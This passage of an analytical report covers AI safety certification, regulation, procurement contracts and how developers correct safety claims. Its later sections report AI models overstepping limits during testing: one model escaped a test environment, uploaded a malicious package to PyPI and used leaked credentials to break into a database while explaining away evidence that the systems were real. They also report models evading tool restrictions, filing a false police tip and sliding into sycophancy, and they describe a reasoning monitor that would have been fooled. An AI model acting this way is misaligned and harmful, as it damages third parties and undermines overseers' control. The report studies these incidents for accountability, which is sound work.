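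For biometric systems, a notified body first reviews the provider's quality management system and technical documents, and it can run its own tests if the provider's aren't good enough. Its certificates share most features of the lift certificate. The European Commission's *Article 44* limits them to four years for stand-alone systems and five for AI in regulated products, and any extension requires a new assessment. If the system stops meeting the requirements and the provider doesn't fix it in time, the notified body must restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate. Four years is still a long time for software, given that Anthropic replaced some of Fable 5's safeguards within a month of launch.

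The Act requires a new assessment after any "substantial modification" to a system. For systems that keep learning in use, it exempts changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment. This exemption is sensible, since nobody could reassess a system after every change, but a buyer should ask for the list of planned changes because the certificate may cover behaviour that no assessor has yet seen.

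Under the presumption of conformity in the fourth row of the table, a company that follows the standard doesn't have to prove separately that it meets the corresponding requirements. The EU has used this presumption since the 1980s, when, as the European Ombudsman explains, it began to limit many product laws to essential requirements and leave the technical details to standards. But Article 40, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standards, conformity assessment, certificates, registration*, applies the presumption only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". A salesperson who omits that clause is making a claim about the whole system, though the presumption covers only a few requirements.

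Developers of general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, have separate duties, and the models carry no CE mark of their own. If a company builds a hiring tool on one, any mark applies to the tool. The Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Its developer then has to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, and reduce any systemic risks, unless it persuades the European Commission that the model poses none. Developers can use the Code of Practice to show that they meet their duties, but the Commission describes codes as voluntary tools and says that only harmonised standards bring the presumption of conformity. It also says the standards now in development are for high-risk systems, so developers of general-purpose models may wait some time for standards that give them that presumption.

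Many of these rules do not apply yet. The amending law, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports, took effect on 27 July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives these dates:

| Rules | Date |
|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| The same duties for models already on the market by then | 2 August 2027 |
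| Requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |
| Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

A CE mark on an AI medical device in December 2026 shows that the device complies with medical device law, but it is not evidence that the device meets the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A stand-alone system already on the market when those requirements begin to apply is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Authorities can let a system onto the market for a limited time before its assessment is finished, for example to protect public security. Buyers may therefore be offered a legal high-risk system that has not passed an assessment.

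### The United States

CAISI, the AI standards centre within NIST, tests models that developers submit voluntarily. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft among the companies that have done so. "Tested by CAISI" means that government researchers examined some version of the model, perhaps for only one kind of danger. Readers can't tell from the phrase what the researchers found or whether the developer fixed any problems. The test has no general passing score, and it is not a licence.

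In January 2026 CAISI published NIST AI 800-2, draft guidance on automated benchmark tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary, and says such tests "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives". The draft covers how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the results. One practice is to report qualified claims, which the Princeton researchers supported, though they wanted more qualifications, such as a warning that a single run does not establish reliable performance. A developer could truthfully write that it "followed NIST AI 800-2", and a hurried buyer might conclude that NIST had checked the model. But the developer would only have followed advice on method, and its model could still have scored badly.

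President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), added a second voluntary route. It requires agencies to develop a classified test of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models score high enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

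A high score on this test means that the model is more dangerous, so reading "covered" as "approved" would be a mistake. A developer might also advertise that its model stayed below the threshold, but outsiders couldn't check what that meant because the test is classified. Even if they could, the test measures only hacking ability.

Some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that the final order explicitly forbids this, but the wording only prevents the order's section on frontier models from being read as authorising mandatory licensing or pre-clearance. The government can still use other powers. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to require approval for foreign access to Fable 5. The White House's public summary, *President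 Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), accurately describes the limit as applying to the order, but readers could easily mistake it for a promise about all government action.

### California's rule on misleading statements

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, regulates what AI developers publish. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. With each new model, they also have to summarize their risk assessments publicly and say how far outside evaluators took part. The state doesn't grade the results, so a buyer can infer from "SB 53 compliant" that a developer made the required disclosures, but not that its model is safe.

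The law also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

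In the invented launch post for the biological weapons classifier, the developer claims, "Our safeguards withstood 300 hours of expert attack." This claim about catastrophic risk is arguably misleading, because two testers got usable answers and only the last part of the testing covered the classifier that shipped. The developer would reply that nobody found a universal jailbreak and that its staff wrote the sentence in good faith. Whether their belief in the claim was reasonable could depend on whether the person who approved the post had seen the test log. A developer can answer that question much more easily if it keeps the log, the draft and the reasons for each change.

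The rule has large gaps. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A false claim that a chatbot gives safe advice on dosages would normally fall outside the rule, though ordinary consumer protection law might apply. The rule also applies only to developers, so the buyer who wrote "proven safe" in a purchasing memo has not broken it. In the EU, the AI Office can fine companies it directly supervises for giving it misleading information, whereas California's rule also protects people who see only the advertisement.

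### Britain and Singapore

The UK AI Security Institute called itself a secondary check and not a regulator in its 2024 description of its approach to evaluations. It also wrote that its tests are not comprehensive assessments of a system's safety and are not meant to designate any system as safe. The developer remains responsible for the decision to release. When a company lists the institute among its testers, readers can infer only that skilled people had some access to the model, unless they also have the findings.

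Singapore's AI Verify is a testing framework and set of software tools that companies can use to test their own systems and get a report. According to its documentation, it does not set ethical standards or guarantee that a tested system is completely safe or free from risk or bias. If a company's marketing staff then call the system "verified", the tool's name makes it almost inevitable that buyers will mistake the test for certification, and they won't see the disclaimer unless they read the documentation.

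The July 2026 guidance from an international network of government testing bodies (NAAIMES, 2026) also limits its scope. It excludes tests of safeguards, tests of AI agents and the interpretation of results, so an evaluator could follow all of it and still draw the wrong conclusion from a score.

### What public buyers ask for

American federal agencies mostly ask for documents and testing. A 2025 memo from the White House budget office requires them to test "high-impact" AI before using it and monitor it afterwards. A second memo, from December 2025, requires agencies that buy language models to obtain the acceptable use policy, a model or system card, guidance for users, and a way to report bad outputs. But that memo is about whether models are truthful and politically neutral, so an agency may have a system card on file without anyone there having read the sections on biology or hacking.

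According to NIST, CAISI has also agreed to support AI purchasing by helping the General Services Administration, the government's central buyer, with evaluation for USAi, a platform where agencies can try different models. This should help agencies that lack their own testers, but it also creates a new risk that staff will assume a model on the platform is cleared for any task.

British guidance relies largely on questions. A government policy note lists optional questions for departments to put to bidders, including whether they used AI to write the bid and whether AI will be part of the service. A truthful "yes" helps the buyer decide what to examine, but it is not evidence of how well the AI works. Neither country's documents include a request for a certificate that a model is safe, so a supplier can offer whatever certificate it has.

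Often that is a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to control its work. Outside auditors check, for example, that the company assesses risks, assigns responsibility and corrects mistakes. They normally return every year and renew the certificate every three years. The certificate names the part of the organisation it covers, and the auditors can suspend it. It therefore has every feature of the lift certificate, but it certifies how the organisation works. A company could follow its procedures and still release a model that anyone can jailbreak, provided it had recorded the risk and decided to accept it.

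Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained this certificate. For about a year, starting four months later, its biological weapons classifiers did not run on contractors' traffic. The auditors may still have done their job well, since the contractors' platforms may have been outside the audit's scope and auditors look only at samples. But a buyer who took the certificate as evidence that the classifiers were running on all traffic would have been wrong.

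### Three tests cited as proof

Suppliers and public bodies have cited tests as proof of safety in at least three well-documented cases.

Pieces Technologies sold software that summarises patients' records for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. In 2024 the Texas attorney general concluded that the company's figures were probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals about safety. Pieces denied wrongdoing and settled, agreeing to explain how it calculates such figures. By the zero-failure formula, the company would have needed about 300,000 independent summaries without a severe error to support the advertised rate with 95% confidence, so hospitals could have roughly checked the claim by asking how many summaries people had reviewed.

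Evolv Technology, which sells AI weapons scanners to schools and stadiums, claimed that a British government security agency had tested its scanner. The BBC reported in February 2024 that the agency doesn't do this kind of testing. Evolv then said that a private company had tested the scanner using the agency's standards, so its claim had credited the agency with a test that only used the agency's standards. Even the private company told the BBC it would be wrong to say it had "validated" the system. Later that year, the US Federal Trade Commission accused Evolv of exaggerating what its scanners could detect.

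In the third case, London's Metropolitan Police is both the buyer and a public authority. It has defended its live facial recognition by citing a 2023 National Physical Laboratory study, which found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups at the settings the police use. A false match may lead officers to stop the wrong person, and the same study found more false matches for Black people at more permissive settings. The stricter settings the police use produced so few false matches that the test had little power to detect a difference. The police can fairly say that these settings produce few false matches, but the lack of a significant difference is much weaker evidence that the system is unbiased.

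None of these products is a general-purpose model, which would be even harder to judge from one test because of its range of uses. In all three cases, a buyer or a citizen could have found the problem by comparing the claim with the test.

### Comparing the claim with the test

*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), Stanford's guide for policymakers, centres on asking what a company claims, what it tested, and whether the two match. Its example is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions on which even experts with doctorates get only 65% right. A high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It is weaker support for a claim about specialised science in general, because the test leaves out fields such as medicine and engineering and has no open-ended questions. It gives little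 support to a claim of general graduate-level reasoning.

One recommended way to find out why a claim and a test don't match is to check five kinds of validity. Suppose a hospital group wants software that drafts discharge letters, and the supplier says its model scored 92% on a multiple-choice patient safety exam.

| Validity | General question | The hospital's question |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover all the relevant cases? | Did the exam include children, pregnancy and rare drugs? |
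| Criterion | Does the score agree with a trusted measure? | Do models with higher scores make fewer errors when pharmacists check their letters? |
| Construct | Does it measure the intended ability? | Does picking one answer out of four show that a model can write a safe letter? |
| External | Do the results carry over to other settings? | Did the testers use notes as messy as ours? |
| Consequential | What happens when people use the score? | Will doctors check letters less carefully because the model "passed"? |

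Whether an evaluation result applies in a hospital depends partly on how staff will access the model. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* found that up to 21% of prompts got inconsistent answers when researchers repeated them, and that a model often answered a question when accessed one way but refused it when accessed another. A score from the developer's interface may therefore not apply to the hospital's software.

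Salaudeen and colleagues want developers to state which claims their evaluations support, and why, before anyone uses a system in a critical field such as healthcare. Barnett and Thiergart's proposal that developers publish and justify their assumptions would serve the same purpose. The Stanford guide was written mainly for claims about ability, and it describes its own grading of GPQA as subjective. A buyer can use it to see that the evidence doesn't match the claim, but somebody still has to decide how many bad letters the hospital should tolerate.

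### The case for pass marks

A hospital group has to make a yes-or-no decision about buying the software. Its purchasing manager can't read a 319-page system card for every bid, and probably couldn't judge a safety case with 20 defeaters. Without a pass mark, the manager is likely to rely on the brand or the best sales presentation. A pass mark also helps a small supplier compete with a famous one, and makes it harder for a buyer to lower its standards in exchange for a good price. People already rely on lifts, medicines and electrical plugs this way, without being expected to read the test reports.

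This is a strong argument for having certificates, but it doesn't justify treating today's evaluations as certificates. A pass can mislead if the test is too small or if suppliers can keep retaking it. Suppose the standard is a serious error in fewer than 1% of letters, and a supplier passes by producing 300 letters in a row without a serious error.

- A model with a true error rate of 1% passes about 5% of the time, which looks reassuring.
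- If the supplier makes ten trivial revisions and tests each one, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.
- A much better model, with an error rate of 0.2%, fails about 45% of the time.

A larger test distinguishes the two models more reliably. With 1,000 letters and up to four serious errors allowed, the better model passes about 95% of the time and the worse one about 3%. But retakes still raise the worse model's chance of passing, so the certificate has to report every attempt, and the assessor needs to see the failed ones to do that.

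A certificate can also include the caveats that people usually lose, such as the version, the permitted use, the expiry date and the grounds for revoking it, and still give the manager a yes or no. The hospital would then read "passed for drafting discharge letters that a doctor checks, version 4.2, until February 2028" instead of "certified safe". These conditions should be part of the certificate's title. Otherwise the supplier will put a badge on its website and leave the conditions in a file, as can already happen with the CE mark.

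### A contract clause

A buyer doesn't have to wait for a regulator, since a contract can create most of these features between two parties. This one is for the hospital group, and a lawyer would need to adapt it:

1. **Scope.** The Supplier warrants that version 4.2 of the Software, with the settings in Schedule A, met the Standard when the Assessor tested it from 1 to 19 February 2027. The warranty covers drafts of discharge letters in English that a doctor checks before sending. It does not cover dosage advice, diagnosis or unsupervised use.
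2. **Standard.** The Assessor drew 1,000 cases at random from the Buyer's past records, which the Supplier had not seen. Two pharmacists checked each letter. The Software passes if no more than four letters contain an error that could seriously harm a patient.
3. **Assessor.** The Buyer chooses the Assessor, who reports to both parties. The Supplier must disclose every earlier attempt at this test, including failures.
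4. **Expiry.** The warranty ends on 19 February 2028. It ends sooner if anyone changes the model, its instructions, its safeguards or its connected tools, unless the Assessor confirms in writing that the Software still meets the Standard. The Supplier must give 30 days' notice of any such change, or immediate notice of an urgent security repair.
5. **Surveillance.** Each month the Buyer checks 300 letters chosen at random and sends the results to the Assessor.
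6. **Suspension and revocation.** The Buyer may suspend use at once if a monthly check finds five or more serious errors, or if either party learns of a fault that could make the test result wrong. The Assessor revokes the pass if the Supplier does not correct the fault within 30 days. The Supplier then refunds fees for the period of suspension.
7. **Public statements.** Neither party may describe the Software as "safe", "certified" or "approved" on the basis of this test. Any statement that mentions the result must include the version, the permitted use and the expiry date.

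The trigger in the sixth term should seldom go off by accident. A model that makes serious errors in 0.4% of letters, the highest rate that could pass the original test, would produce five or more such letters in a month's sample less than 1% of the time. A model with a serious error rate of 3% would do so in about 19 months out of 20.

Suppliers will object most to the fourth term, because many run one shared model for all their customers and update it whenever they like. A supplier that can't keep an old version running could offer the hospital early access to the new one, so that the Assessor can repeat the test before the change. A single hospital may lack the bargaining power to insist on either. A national health service or a group of hospitals buying together might have it, and they could share the cost of the pharmacists.

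## Correcting or withdrawing a safety claim

Unlike a certificate, a published safety claim usually has no issuing body that can revoke it. It stays online unchanged while the model, its users and its attackers change. Readers will keep relying on a claim that no longer holds unless its author notices and tells them.

### What should reopen a claim

An author can narrow a claim, suspend it by telling readers not to rely on it while someone checks it, or withdraw it.

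| Event | Usual response | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the model or its safeguards | Narrow the claim to the old version | Withdraw it once nobody can use the old version |
| New tools or access | Narrow it to the old set-up | Suspend it if most users already have the new tools |
| Stronger elicitation | Suspend it and repeat the test with the new method | Withdraw it if the ability appears |
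| Confirmed break | Withdraw it | Narrow it if the break is milder than the kind the claim rules out |
| Fault in the test | Suspend it at once | Withdraw it if the fault could have produced the result |
| Incident in use | Suspend it until someone knows whether the claim covered those conditions | Withdraw it if it did |

If the test was sound, "We found no takeovers in August 2026" stays true whatever happens later. When something has to be withdrawn, it is usually the conclusion the author drew from that finding. For example, after Anthropic updated Fable 5's classifier, the bug bounty result was still true but out of date.

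A system can also change without a new version number. Kasneci and Kasneci point out that an AI agent with persistent memory can store misleading content and later treat it as established knowledge. They offer no new data and say nobody has established how common this is. But anyone making a claim about such an agent should test a copy with several months of memories as well as a fresh one.

Srivastava proposes recording which components each piece of evidence depends on, so that a change to one component invalidates only the evidence that depends on it. Suppose a company's server rejects large refunds whatever its AI agent writes. If the company changes the model, its evidence that this check works is still valid, but it needs new evidence that the agent seldom requests such refunds. Srivastava acknowledges that the method is untested. It will also fail whenever someone overlooks a dependency.

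### Writing in an expiry date and keeping a log

In its 2025 pilot report, Anthropic limited its argument to its "Summer 2025 frontier models" and to harm from the models' own actions. These limits make it hard to extend the claim to a later model. But they don't set an expiry date for the claim, and people may use a model for years while attackers' tools improve.

The developer of the invented model Alder 2 could add this to its claim about the 24 simulated networks:

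"This claim covers Alder 2.0 with the tools listed above. It expires on 7 March 2027 unless we repeat the test and renew the claim here. It expires earlier if we change the model or its tools, if anyone reports a takeover we can reproduce, or if we find a fault in the test. After it expires, we no longer claim to have current evidence on this question."

The last sentence matters most because it makes the claim lapse if the developer forgets about it or is too busy to review it. Six months is a judgement call, and the developer should choose a shorter period if outsiders are improving their methods quickly.

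A public change log then records what happened to the claim:

| Published | Known since | Status | Change and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 September 2026 | | Current | We estimate a 4% chance that an unskilled attacker could take over a small network |
| 5 October 2026 | 5 October | Narrowed | Covers version 2.0 only, because version 2.1 can browse the web |
| 4 November 2026 | 2 November | Suspended | On six of the 24 networks, a set-up error put the target files out of anyone's reach |
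| 18 November 2026 | 16 November | Replaced | We repaired the six networks and repeated the test. Alder 2.0 took over two. New estimate: 12% |

The new estimate, (2 + 1)/(24 + 2), uses the same Bayesian formula as the old one. The "known since" column shows how long the developer took to tell readers. The developer should keep every earlier wording available, as METR did when it published both versions of its sabotage review.

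Developers seldom work this way. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says the company publishes a system card with each model and a risk report every three to six months, and is now adding standalone reports between them. This gets news out sooner but spreads the record across more documents. Someone who opens a June system card has no reason to look for a September post that changes its meaning, unless the card links to it. Even small edits can be hard to follow. The metadata for that report's web page shows a change, possibly a trivial one, the day after publication, but the date at the top is still 9 October.

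### How Anthropic revised its July explanation

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its records of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents in which it had (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic said on 30 July that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment online (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026).

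Claude had been told in its prompts that it had no internet access, and it repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic concluded that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. Anthropic therefore described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the model.

On 9 September Anthropic withdrew that explanation. It wrote that it should not have made "such strong claims about what Claude believed" based only on what Claude said. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database.

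Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 had really been mistaken by restarting it partway through the incident and editing the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model individual results from the incident without the context, they were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing.

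Anthropic found that one type of monitor it was testing would have made the same mistake Anthropic had. The monitor, which checks a model's written reasoning for sabotage, would have missed the incident because it accepted Mythos 5's claim that the environment was simulated.

The count was also wrong because Anthropic's first search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR. Those transcripts included a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of "similar or worse severity". It also added a test in which the only way to succeed is to go outside the permitted targets. It set stricter requirements for testing partners and gave METR wide access for an independent investigation.

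The UK AISI's tests are further evidence that misconfiguration was not the whole problem. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of AISI's 43 runs. AISI had deliberately switched on internet access, which was its standard practice at the time but has since changed.

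OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become excessively flattering. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had done well in tests, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured flattery. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update anyway. It said it would now treat such problems as reasons to block a launch, even when test scores were good.

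### The October report on unintended actions

The September wording about severity mattered because on 9 October Anthropic described more cases from its evaluations and internal use, which it considered significantly less severe than the four earlier incidents. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. A reader who had shortened the September claim to "no other cases" would now think it false.

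On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had asked the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carry them out. This was safe only if the model could recognise which actions had consequences for other people.

Anthropic told Philadelphia police about a false homicide tip from its AI on 7 October, 81 days after the tip and two days before the public report, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The site had marked the tip as spam, but the police still called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Publishing separate dates for discovery and disclosure would help outsiders tell whether such a delay came from slow detection,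 which calls for better monitoring, or from slow disclosure, which calls for a deadline.

Anthropic judged that all the cases had minimal real-world impact. It briefed the White House, notified each government agency involved and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but without the names outsiders cannot check Anthropic's judgement in most of the cases. They could check it in the Philadelphia case because the police spoke publicly.

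### Why old claims survive a correction

People can keep relying on information after it has been retracted, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In a classic experiment, Johnson and Seifert (1994) gave people a series of messages about a warehouse fire. They first read that a closet contained paint and gas cylinders, and later that it had been empty. People remembered the correction but still used the paint and gas to explain details of the fire. They did so less when the correction came with another cause, such as arson.

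Estimates differ on how much a false claim still influences people after it is corrected. *Debunking* (Chan and colleagues, 2017) combined 52 samples with 6,878 people. Corrections reduced belief in false claims by 1.14 to 1.33 standard deviations, a large effect, but people who had seen both the claim and its correction still differed by 0.75 to 1.06 standard deviations from people who had seen neither. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 people and found a much smaller remaining influence, a correlation of −0.05, or about a tenth of a standard deviation. Both analyses found that some influence remains on average. They used different sets of studies, so neither figure reliably predicts the effect of a particular correction.

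Walter and Tukachinsky also found that corrections worked less well when the original source was credible, when people had heard the claim several times, or when time had passed before the correction. Corrections worked better when they were coherent and came from the source of the original claim. A developer is therefore well placed to correct its own claims, but it should do so quickly. Chan and colleagues found that false beliefs persisted more when people had thought of reasons to support them, as a buyer does when writing a memo to defend a purchase.

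Authors sometimes avoid repeating the old claim in case they reinforce it. Ecker, Hogan and Lewandowsky (2017) found the opposite in an experiment with news reports, where retractions worked better if they explicitly repeated the misinformation. None of these experiments tested an AI company's correction, but they suggest that it should state the old claim, reject it and supply a replacement. In September Anthropic could have put this at the top of its July post:

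"Correction, 9 September 2026: We said here that Claude attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated. We no longer think so. Claude had considerable evidence that they were real, and it tended to explain that evidence away."

Writing only "We have updated our analysis" would leave readers with the July explanation, because it gives them nothing to replace it. A developer should also correct the headline or opening paragraph that made the claim and any system card that repeats it, and write to reporters and customers who relied on it. Otherwise the old version will keep circulating. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* covered the September assessment in some detail, yet still gave the old explanation that the environment had misled Claude and "the model believed it".

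### Why a developer might stay silent

According to Fortune, the organisations affected by the July incidents had not detected the intrusions before Anthropic told them. If Anthropic had said nothing, they might never have found out. After disclosing the incidents, Anthropic received days of headlines about hacking, followed by more in September and October. A rival that never searched its transcripts would have had no incidents to report and might have looked safer.

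The disincentive therefore affects how hard developers look for incidents as well as what they publish. Developers can partly remedy this by reporting the size and method of the search beside the number of incidents. "Four incidents in a scan of 481 million transcripts" is more reassuring than "no known incidents" from a company that has not looked, and buyers should ask every supplier for both figures.

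Some evidence from other fields suggests that admitting an error does less damage than people fear. Lu and colleagues (2013), in *The Retraction Penalty*, found that after a scientific paper was retracted, citations to its authors' earlier work fell by 6.9% a year relative to similar papers. There was no such fall when the authors had reported the error themselves. Self-reported errors may more often be honest mistakes, which would explain part of the difference.

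Hospitals are a closer comparison because their mistakes harm other people. The University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation where it was at fault. Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that new claims then fell from 7.03 to 4.52 per 100,000 patient visits, and lawsuits from 2.13 to 0.75. The study had no comparison hospital, so the programme may not have caused the whole fall. The result also may not carry over to AI companies, because rivals can quote a company's admissions in a sales pitch, whereas patients seldom choose a hospital by its error reports.

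Regulators could encourage AI developers to correct misleading safety claims by waiving fines for those who do so promptly, while leaving them liable for any harm. US aviation authorities already do something similar for pilots, generally waiving penalties for those who report an unintentional violation within ten days. A rule for AI developers would need a limit on repeat use, or companies could overstate every result before a launch and correct it afterward.

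Mandatory reporting keeps developers from benefiting by staying silent about problems they find. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. But the law defines such incidents narrowly, and a false tip to the police would almost certainly not qualify. Because the deadline starts at discovery, a company can also avoid reporting by not looking for problems, so regulators would have to require regular searches too.

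Putting expiry dates on safety claims may be the easiest way to encourage corrections, though nobody has tested them for this purpose. If a developer has promised to review a claim in March, narrowing it then looks like routine maintenance rather than an admission of failure. Without that promise, staff who propose the change have to argue for publishing bad news that nobody has asked for.
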